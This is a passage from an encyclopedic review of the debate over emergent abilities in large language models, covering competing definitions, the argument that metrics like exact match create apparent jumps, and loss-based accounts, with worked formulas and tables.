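In a looser sense, an ability is emergent if a model has it without explicit training. A 2021 report on large models described GPT-3's few-shot performance as emergent in this sense, neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. Rogers and Luccioni note that "without explicit training" can mean either that the training data contained nothing that could have taught the ability, or that the data may have contained it without the developers knowing.

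The first reading would be remarkable if true, but it is very hard to establish. Companies rarely publish their training data, and even with open data there is no accepted method for tracing an output to the texts behind it. Even a newly written test may closely resemble something in the data. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that there is no evidence of any emergent property in this sense.

The second reading is easy to satisfy. ChatGPT produced plausible (though often illegal) chess moves, which it could have learned from the many records of chess games on the web. An ability like this is emergent only relative to what the developers had noticed in the data, which makes training, in Rogers and Luccioni's phrase, "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". They also found that some authors use "emergent" to mean nearly the opposite, applying it to whatever a model learns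 in pre-training, where "learned" would be enough.

### A simpler mechanism inside the network

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that test scores cannot establish emergence, whatever the shape of the curve. They model emergence on the relation between molecules and fluids. A physicist describing water molecule by molecule needs the position and momentum of every one, but fluid dynamics can predict the flow using only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. These coarse-grained variables "screen off" the details, meaning that someone who knows them would not predict the flow any better by also knowing what each molecule is doing.

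In a language model, the weights and activations correspond to the molecules. Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if a small set of internal variables explains or predicts the behaviour in the same way. They consider an abrupt change neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a computer program may fail every test until someone adds the last loop and then pass them all without having an emergent ability.

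"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" sets a stricter standard for emergence in language models than in crystals or gases. In physics, complex structure arises from many simple, nearly identical parts, which the paper calls "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because it takes in complexity from its training text, and training adjusts each weight individually. Its impressive behaviour might therefore only reflect what went in. Other knowledge-in systems, such as flocks of birds, do show emergence, but researchers can describe both the local rules each bird follows and the motion of the flock.

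Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- A new internal organisation arises as the system grows, and allows a simpler description.
- A rapid transition leads to such an organisation.
- The system forms compressed representations and makes use of them.
- It discovers a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it to solve different ones.

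The list is looser than their main requirement. They write at one point that meeting one or more of the conditions is enough, in which case a model that merely generalised well would qualify without anyone examining its internals. They also call for the "identification" of the coarse-grained variables, which, taken literally, would mean that an ability becomes emergent only when someone identifies its mechanism. It is more sensible to require that the mechanism exist, and to treat identifying it as evidence that it does.

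Few abilities have been tested this way, and Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about a favourable example, a Transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, but a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

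Induction heads may be a better candidate for emergence. A description of two attention heads is enough to predict how a small model will continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and removing those heads removes the ability. But induction heads are not emergent under the 2022 definition, because they form in models of very different sizes.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also wants a definition based on what happens inside the network, but is less optimistic about explaining the abilities. Havlík considers them emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons, and the only way to find out what a network will learn is to train it. On this view, the rival definitions describe different aspects of one phenomenon. However, the criterion applies to nearly any neural network. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent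 in roughly this philosophical sense, but point out that a simple network for classifying sentiment is too.

### Hard cases

The 58 BIG-Bench tasks with smooth improvement include answering questions about a small table of penguins, a skill that presumably no developer set out to teach. It is emergent in the loose sense but clearly not in the sharp one. Wei and colleagues exclude it, but it can still fit their one-sentence definition: if the smallest models are at chance and the largest do well, the ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, even if performance improves gradually. Ruling it out requires their further statement that performance stays near chance up to a threshold. For Krakauer and colleagues, whether the skill is emergent depends on the mechanism, not the shape of the curve. Havlík objects to the exclusion because it suggests that only surprising abilities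 are emergent.

A harder problem for defining emergence by scale is that some small models outperform older, larger ones. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including odd one out, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 137-billion LaMDA and the 175-billion GPT-3 did not. This PaLM also used less training compute, about half as much as LaMDA but only 8% less than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues mention better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, and conclude that scale is not the only factor. The natural fix is to compare models only within a family, trained in the same way on the same data, and to call an ability emergent only for that family. Even so, Havlík notes that if developers had only ever built large models, the same abilities would exist and none would count as emergent.

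Whether an ability emerges at all can also depend on the model family. TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods. The largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance, while smaller ones did no better than guessing, so the benchmark is on the 2022 list. GPT-3 did not beat chance at any size. This comparison is unfair to GPT-3, because the benchmark's creators selected questions to defeat it. But a version of TruthfulQA also appears in the sorting of BIG-Bench tasks, among those where scores beat chance and were unrelated to scale. The category "emergent with PaLM" has a similar problem. It includes tasks on which every earlier model failed but even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded, and in those cases the difference came from the change of family, not size.

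Better or more training data can lower the number of parameters a model needs for an ability to emerge. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both scored well above chance on MMLU. They used almost the same compute because Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. To answer questions in Persian, models needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters. The size at which instruction tuning helps fell quickly, from 68 billion parameters to 11 billion in a model with a different architecture. A 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with human feedback soon beat much larger models in human ratings.

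Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. If this threshold moves, the rise in performance can still be sharp, but forecasts that apply one model family's threshold to another are weaker. A moving threshold also strengthens Rogers and Luccioni's suspicion that a larger model may do better simply because it has more capacity to absorb training data resembling the test.

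### Whether emergent abilities are in-context learning

Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge. They suggested that multi-step reasoning may need a network with many layers, and that answering factual questions may need enough parameters to store the facts. Another proposal is that most of the abilities on the list are the result of a single one, in-context learning. Large models are better at it, and this improves their scores on many unrelated tasks.

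Berti and colleagues describe the main experiment behind this view, in which Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models from four families, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, on 22 tasks and separated the effect of demonstrations from that of instruction tuning. Without demonstrations, the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves scores without producing genuine reasoning.

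Only one of the two exceptions, the Hinduism test, is on the 2022 list of emergent tasks. Wei and colleagues had classed the other, nonsense-word grammar, as improving smoothly. The in-context view therefore has a single exception, which its defenders can easily concede because it tests memory.

This view explains why such a mixed collection of tasks improved in the same few models. It also fits GPT-3's results on removing stray punctuation from words, where the largest model restored most of the words with demonstrations and few without. And it makes emergence less mysterious. GPT-3's average gain from demonstrations grew fairly steadily with model size, and a steady improvement in one general skill could lift different tasks above chance at different sizes.

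But it does not explain why the sizes differ so much. The largest GPT-3 used demonstrations well on many tasks but still failed Word in Context when given a demonstration. Something specific to the task must also matter, such as knowledge of word meanings or the ability to compare two sentences.

Whether zero-shot results contradict the claim depends on what "in-context learning" means. Adding an instruction to think step by step, with no demonstrations, roughly quadrupled text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K. This is a counterexample if in-context learning means learning from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues' definition also covers instructions, so a defender can reply that the model was learning in context. But under that definition, the claim means little more than that models do tasks when prompted to.

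Berti and colleagues think that later models cast doubt on the findings, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K, a score that is now old. High scores alone do not show where an ability comes from. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment is more informative, because accuracy on competition mathematics rose steeply as training changed the weights, even though the model saw no worked solutions. Learning from the prompt cannot explain that increase, but it may still explain many of the jumps in the 2022 list, which came mostly from models that had no such training and were tested with demonstrations in the prompt.

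## The argument that emergence comes from the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps reported in 2022. They define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model family's outputs on a task as the models grow. They accept that large models do better than small ones, but argue that the same outputs can show a sudden jump under one metric and steady improvement under another.

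The argument has four premises:

1. As models grow, their error rate per token falls smoothly.
2. Exact match and multiple-choice grading, the metrics behind most claims of emergence, distort that error rate.
3. Many tests have too few questions to tell a low score from zero, so small models seem to lack the ability altogether.
4. Scoring the same outputs with a different metric, or adding questions to the test, removes the jump.

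If these hold, a jump in the score need not reflect a sudden change in the model.

Others had raised the idea before Schaeffer and colleagues turned it into a formula and tested its predictions. "Beyond the Imitation Game", the 2022 paper that introduced BIG-Bench, reported that cross-entropy could improve steadily on tasks where accuracy jumped. In the paper that defined emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match might hide a series of small gains.

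### From token errors to exact match

Suppose that the loss per token in a model with N parameters follows a power law,

loss(N) = (c / N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so p = exp(−(c/N)^a), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Exact match gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

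accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to replace, add or delete to turn the model's output into the right answer. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its average is the expected number of wrong tokens:

token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give the following values.

| Probability that a token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
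|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

In a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five wrong tokens on average, but the share of fully correct answers reaches only 11%. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token on average, yet increases that share by 56 percentage points.

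Combining the formulas gives accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (c/N)^a). ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford slides on the paper, points out that this curve can be almost vertical on a logarithmic axis of model size. Its steepness depends on a, not on the length of the answer. Making the answer ten times as long has the same effect as making every model smaller by a factor of 10^(1/a), which moves the curve to the right without changing shape.

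The example in the slides uses an exponent of 10, so accuracy rises from 1% to 90% as the model grows by about half. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for ordinary text, the same rise would require a model more than 10²¹ times as large. Exact match alone therefore cannot turn the slow fall in average loss into a jump. For a jump to occur, the loss on the task's answers has to fall much faster than the loss on text in general.

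### Whether errors on a task fall smoothly

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition give an idea of how much faster the loss on an answer can fall than the average loss on text. The scores were about 1%, 8% and 80% at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. By the formula, these correspond to losses of about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.2 nats on the whole answer. A power law with an exponent of 0.9 fits these losses closely and predicts scores of 1%, 8% and 78%. Between the two largest models, the loss on the answer would have fallen by 91%, while Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a fall of 18% in the average loss on text.

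The best-known jump is therefore consistent with smooth but very fast improvement. However, three points are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable constants, and the smallest of the three scores is approximate.

Scaling laws cannot establish the first premise, because they describe the average over all kinds of text. Schaeffer and colleagues say that any smooth fall is enough for their argument, and they discuss two competing theories. In one, by Caballero and colleagues, the power law breaks at some size and continues with a different slope, so the emergent ability is real. In the other, by Michaud and colleagues, training data consist of many separate subtasks, and a model can do a complex task once it is large enough to have learned all of that task's subtasks. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

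Wei and colleagues had already checked this directly in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They took six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA and measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers alongside the usual scores. On all six tasks, the loss fell as the models grew, even among those of up to 27 billion parameters, whose scores were near random, so these models were improving in a way that the usual scores did not measure.

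This supports the first premise, but the details are less favourable. On the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the point where the score began to rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Jason Wei observes that on modified arithmetic the loss was only slightly smoother than the score. On transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss had a large kink that broke the earlier trend. Exact match cannot be responsible for a kink in the loss, which the argument assumes to be smooth. A change in training might be partly responsible, since the two largest LaMDA models were trained on 292 and 674 billion tokens, and the next two on 132 billion each.

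On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong options fell as well as the loss on the right ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose that a small model always gives one of two options a probability of 0.99, but picks that option at random. Its average loss on the right option is 2.3 nats. A larger model that knows no more, but gives both options 0.5, has a loss of 0.69 nats. Both are right half the time. Some of the smooth improvement in loss may therefore come from less overconfidence and not from greater ability. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. (One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so a single answer changed its score by 3 points.)

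Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising steeply. In the formula, accuracy can only rise as p rises, so this kind of metric cannot make steady improvement per token look like a decline.

A network can change gradually inside even when its loss drops abruptly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, describes a small network learning to tell whether certain input bits contain an odd number of ones. Both its error and its loss drop abruptly during training, but its weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually. This example follows one network during training and doesn't compare models of different sizes.

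### How the two metrics distort errors

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that errors on different tokens are not independent, and in an appendix that the error rate is not constant. The lack of independence weakens their argument less than it seems to. The probability of a whole answer is always the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it, and the loss is calculated from those same probabilities. With sampling at temperature 1, the chance of an exact match on a question is exp(−loss on the whole answer), whether or not the errors are independent.

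Differences between questions matter more. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of the questions in a test and 0.61 on the other half, and all answers have ten tokens. The average p is 0.8, so the formula gives an accuracy of 11%. The actual accuracy would be 46%, nearly all of it from the easier half. On a test with questions of mixed difficulty, exact match will therefore rise earlier and more gradually than p^L predicts, which makes it harder to attribute a sharp rise to the metric.

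Multiple-choice grading gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four successively larger models assign the right one probabilities of 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.58. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves steadily from 0.34 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18.

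This partly answers an objection that Wei and colleagues made in 2022. They called metrics without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice rather than writing a long answer that could be partly right. Multiple-choice grading has a threshold, so it can produce a jump even on these tasks.

But a threshold on each question does not guarantee a jump on a whole benchmark. *From Approximation to Emergence* expresses a thresholded score as

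A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous underlying score for a model of a given scale and τ is the threshold. On a benchmark, Z varies from question to question. If a hundred questions cross the threshold at a hundred different model sizes, the benchmark score climbs one point at a time. It jumps only if many questions cross within a narrow range of sizes, and the metric argument does not explain why they should.

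### Low scores on small tests

A test with 100 questions cannot give a score between 0 and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test and compare it to flipping a coin. After one flip, the observed share of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's real probability of heads.

In the table above, a model with p = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a 200-question test, it would score zero about 82% of the time, and it would need about 10,000 questions to get ten right. Measuring accuracy by individual tokens takes much less data, because the same 200 questions contain 2,000 tokens and the model would get about half of them right.

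To test this premise, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's API in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two demonstrations in each prompt. Once the researchers had generated enough extra questions, all the models scored above chance on both tasks, even with exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

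Berti and colleagues object to how the paper presents these results. The graph that shows a smooth rise plots accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where an increase from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. On the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, which Berti and colleagues consider a significant jump. They also note that the paper calls its formula a qualitative match without giving error bounds or statistical tests.

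The logarithmic graph shows that small models had some of the ability and were improving, which an ordinary graph would not show. This refutes the claim that they lacked it entirely, but the last step is still just as useful to someone who wants correct sums.

Another weakness is the small number of models. The experiment included none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a factor of 26, so it cannot establish how performance changes in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves list too few large models as a reason smooth progress can look sudden. The experiment also used only one model of each size, and Zhao and colleagues reported in 2026 that training runs differing only in their seed can end up with very different scores near the size where a jump occurs.

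### Partial credit for arithmetic

Exact-match accuracy on the arithmetic outputs rose sharply with model size when answers had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs with token edit distance and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. The number of errors also grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, as their formula predicts. Berti and colleagues find some of these curves less smooth than described, with irregularities at several answer lengths.

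They also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000, but edit distance counts a single error, the same as for 9725, which is wrong by 1. Conversely, 9999 is 1 away from 10000 but shares no digits with it.

Popular accounts of the argument tend to blur the distinction between numerical closeness and the number of matching tokens, which is what the experiment counted. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses numerical closeness when it says that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34 does.

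The objection weakens the further claim that the ability to add improves gradually, but it does not undermine the formula, which only needs a metric that tracks the error per token. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model that knows one-digit sums can often get it right without being able to carry. Havlík makes the related point that researchers who use a continuous metric also have to interpret its values against a baseline that makes sense for the task. A program that guessed every digit at random would get about one in ten right.

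Wei and colleagues had tried partial credit in 2022 and reached the opposite result. They scored three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers on every metric BIG-Bench provides for them, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an output with those in one or more reference answers. Performance jumped on every metric.

However, a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that BLEU takes a geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that match the reference, so an output without a matching four-word sequence scores zero. Even the perfect answer "hello there general" scores zero because it has only three words. In their simulations, a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. The sharpness of these metrics makes the three tasks weaker evidence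 against the metric argument, but it does not explain the kink in the loss for the phonetic alphabet.

### Emergence scores in BIG-Bench

The outputs of most other model families were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that a real ability should appear under any reasonable metric, while a jump created by measurement should appear only under certain ones. To detect jumps, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench paper:

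emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. The emergence score is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. Steady improvement in n equal steps gives an emergence score of n, while a long flat stretch followed by one large step gives a much higher value.

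At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Only four metrics appeared on it, and two of them, multiple-choice grading and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The paper does not state how high a score must be to count as emergence, and participants in a journal club that discussed it could not work out the cutoff (King, 2024, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*). They also wondered why the metric labelled simply "accuracy" showed no emergence in this analysis, when the rest of the paper treats accuracy as a metric that tends to produce it.

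Berti and colleagues give the cutoff as 100 and consider it too strict. They imagine four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the square root of the median squared step is 10, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5. This is far below the cutoff, although the last step looks like a jump. If the first three models had scored 5%, 5.5% and 6%, the emergence score would have been 170. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but the 8.5 in their example is below that range too.

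The emergence score can also be biased towards coarse metrics. When exact match gives several small models a score of zero, the steps between them are zero, and the median may be tiny or zero too. A continuous metric would register small differences between the same models, which would raise the median and lower the emergence score. Exact match may therefore produce higher emergence scores partly because of how the formula treats flat stretches.

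The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use each metric. If nearly all the tasks used these two metrics, the metrics would account for nearly all the emergent tasks whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, and that the jumps do not appear under the others.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, someone who looks through every combination will probably find some jumps that are only noise. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to about 88,000. The warning still applies, especially to tests with only a few dozen questions.

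### LaMDA under the Brier score

LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grading and switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues report that this covered only three tasks, and that one task, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original metric.

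The Brier score has the same weakness as the loss in this kind of test. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99 has an average Brier score of 0.49, while one that gives both options 0.5 has a better score of 0.25. The score can therefore improve gradually as the probabilities become less extreme, even if the model still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong options directly, as Wei and colleagues did.

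The result also may not extend to other models and benchmarks. Du et al. (2024) found jumps on MMLU even under the Brier score, and results on multiple-choice tests are still not easy to forecast.

### Creating jumps in vision models

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one where nobody has reported one. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the paper, reports that Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no claims of emergence in large vision models. They therefore trained small vision networks of several sizes and invented harsher metrics for them.

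The first networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the networks grew, the average squared error of their reconstructions fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues then measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.003. On this metric, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain network size.

A second, similar experiment used Transformers that label handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with model size, but it seemed to jump suddenly when the model had to label several characters correctly to get any credit. A third experiment, with networks that recognise handwritten digits, gave the same result when the network had to get up to ten digits right at once.

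These experiments show that a metric can produce a curve like the published ones when a network is improving smoothly. A sudden change in a model could produce the same curve, so the experiments don't show which happened in GPT-3 or LaMDA. Evidence that the metric is responsible in language models has to come from rescoring those models' outputs with a different metric.

### Whether partial credit is the right measure

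Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argues that they still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Exact match may still be the best measure of whether a model is useful for arithmetic, even if it distorts the error per token.

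This reply is consistent with the four premises but not with what readers often infer from them, that a jump in exact match is not a real event. A model can go from giving almost no usable answers to giving mostly usable ones, even if its underlying improvement is smooth.

Windows on Theory makes a similar point with an athlete who is training to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once the jumps approach one metre. Many practical tasks have similar thresholds. A long chain of reasoning can fail because of one wrong step, even if no grader requires every step to be correct. In such cases, p^L describes both the task and the metric.

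The blog adds that people often cannot break a complex task into simple, predictable parts until they have solved it. A smooth measure may exist that nobody knows how to construct in advance. The ReFORM slides also question whether the abilities people care about are generally smooth functions of individual token probabilities.

A metric can also improve smoothly without making abilities predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. Wei granted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match in larger models, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one. When he checked in 2022, he found that the loss changed more smoothly, but he could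 not use it to forecast the jumps.

Wei answers two other complaints about the graphs. One is that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the steep rise between about 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. The other, which Rogers and Luccioni share, is that testing models of intermediate sizes would make the curves smooth. He replies that performance would still be flat below some size, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. That reply is weaker when the curve is flat only because the test is too small, as it was for GPT-3's arithmetic.

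Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He also said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments involved rescoring existing models, so they don't support such a forecast.

The published paper is more careful, stating that nothing in it "should be interpreted as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities", and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because their developers had kept them private. They also know of no study of whether people's judgements of a model's answers have thresholds. If they do, a model that improves smoothly might seem to its users to have improved suddenly.

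## Sudden gains that remain under continuous metrics

A jump caused by the metric should disappear when researchers rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found benchmarks where the jump remained. They also questioned plotting scores against model size. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters and less training compute, because Meta trained it on more tokens and filtered the data better. Du and colleagues therefore compared models by their pre-training loss, which reflects both size and data.

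### Models with the same loss

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Every model used the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

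Plotting scores against loss put the snapshots of all three large models on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, two models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA. Plotting scores against compute gave separate curves for the models on most benchmarks. A small model trained for a long time can therefore match a large one trained briefly if both have reached the same loss.

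On eight of the benchmarks, including TriviaQA and RACE, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K and C-Eval (a Chinese set of exam questions), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference. RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice questions with demonstrations in the prompt, but RACE supplies the passage containing the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of subjects such as law, history and mathematics.

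The evidence for the threshold is limited because only three training runs, one for each larger model size, show scores rising above chance on the four late benchmarks. All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on these benchmarks, so they confirm only the flat part of the curve. Published results for other models were not enough to test the threshold either. LLaMA and Pythia models also had similar scores at equal loss, but no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's snapshots.

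The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on the tokenizer, since a long token is usually harder to predict than a short one. A loss of 2.2 nats per token on one corpus may therefore correspond to a different level of skill on another. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. They did not train models with a different optimiser or a fundamentally different architecture.

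### Why a better Brier score can mean nothing

To test the metric argument, Du and colleagues rescored their MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics. One of these, the probability the model assigned to the correct option, stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold and then rose, as accuracy did.

The other was the Brier score, which improved even before the threshold. This looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues had described, but the Brier score also improves when a model merely becomes less overconfident. Du and colleagues calculated how far this could go on questions with four options, each correct equally often. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four. Two models that ignore the question, one always giving option A a probability of 1 and the other giving each option 0.25, would get these scores:

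- Always A: the score is 0 on a quarter of the questions and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5.
- Equal probabilities: the score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

Only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and Du and colleagues' models did not score below that until their loss fell to the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers to BIG-Bench tasks. The published scores are so low that Du and colleagues guess they were divided by the number of answer options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than a model that gives every option the same probability, and the smaller models would have improved smoothly only because they became less overconfident.

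Du and colleagues' flat GSM8K curve is open to the original objection because they scored it only by exact match on the final answer, not with a continuous metric.

### A definition based on loss

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. They write performance above chance as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

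where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as the loss falls.

This explains why the model size at which an ability appears differs so much between model families. Consider the scaling law that DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose some ability requires a loss below 2.0 on DeepMind's data. The formula then gives the size a model needs for each amount of training.

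| Training tokens | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 30 billion | No size is enough |
| 100 billion | 350 billion |
| 300 billion | 16 billion |
| 1 trillion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 trillion | 2.5 billion |

A researcher who trained every model on 100 billion tokens would conclude that the ability needs hundreds of billions of parameters, even though a model that fits on a laptop would have it if trained on 3 trillion tokens.

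Like the 2022 definition, the one-sentence version can include abilities that improve gradually from the start. The formula is stricter because it requires performance to stay at chance while the loss falls over some range. Neither version requires a sharp rise after the threshold.

### The same perplexity with different abilities

Models with equal loss can differ in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training models that had learned mostly from English text on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. In one version, a fifth of the new training text was English, while the other version had none.

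They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (so lower is better), on Basque text that the models had not seen. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the results were:

| | With English | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Basque text | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy on Basque benchmarks | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy on pattern tasks | 47.8% | 29.4% |

The model trained without English was slightly better at predicting Basque but seven points worse at answering questions in it. The pattern tasks suggest why. They need almost no language, so they measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque. In one, the prompt contains lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85", and the model has to infer that the answer is the largest number.

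When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained without English, its score on the pattern tasks fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered. The Basque benchmark scores of the versions trained with and without English did not separate clearly until about step 3,000. The version with English suddenly gained 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. The cause of the difference therefore came well before its effect on the benchmarks, and the perplexity curves showed neither.

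Elhady and colleagues attribute the damage to how far the weights moved. After 1,000 steps, the weights had moved 15 times as far from their starting values without English as with it. Including English in only the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage. Averaging the weights with their earlier values during training also prevented most of it, without any English.

They present these results as a challenge to the claim that loss determines ability. The results do limit that claim, but Du and colleagues had made it only for models trained on one fixed mixture of text. Here the mixtures differed, and the matching perplexities were measured only on Basque. The gap also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque well, scored 55.8% with English in the mixture and 54.8% without it.

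### Facts that compete for capacity

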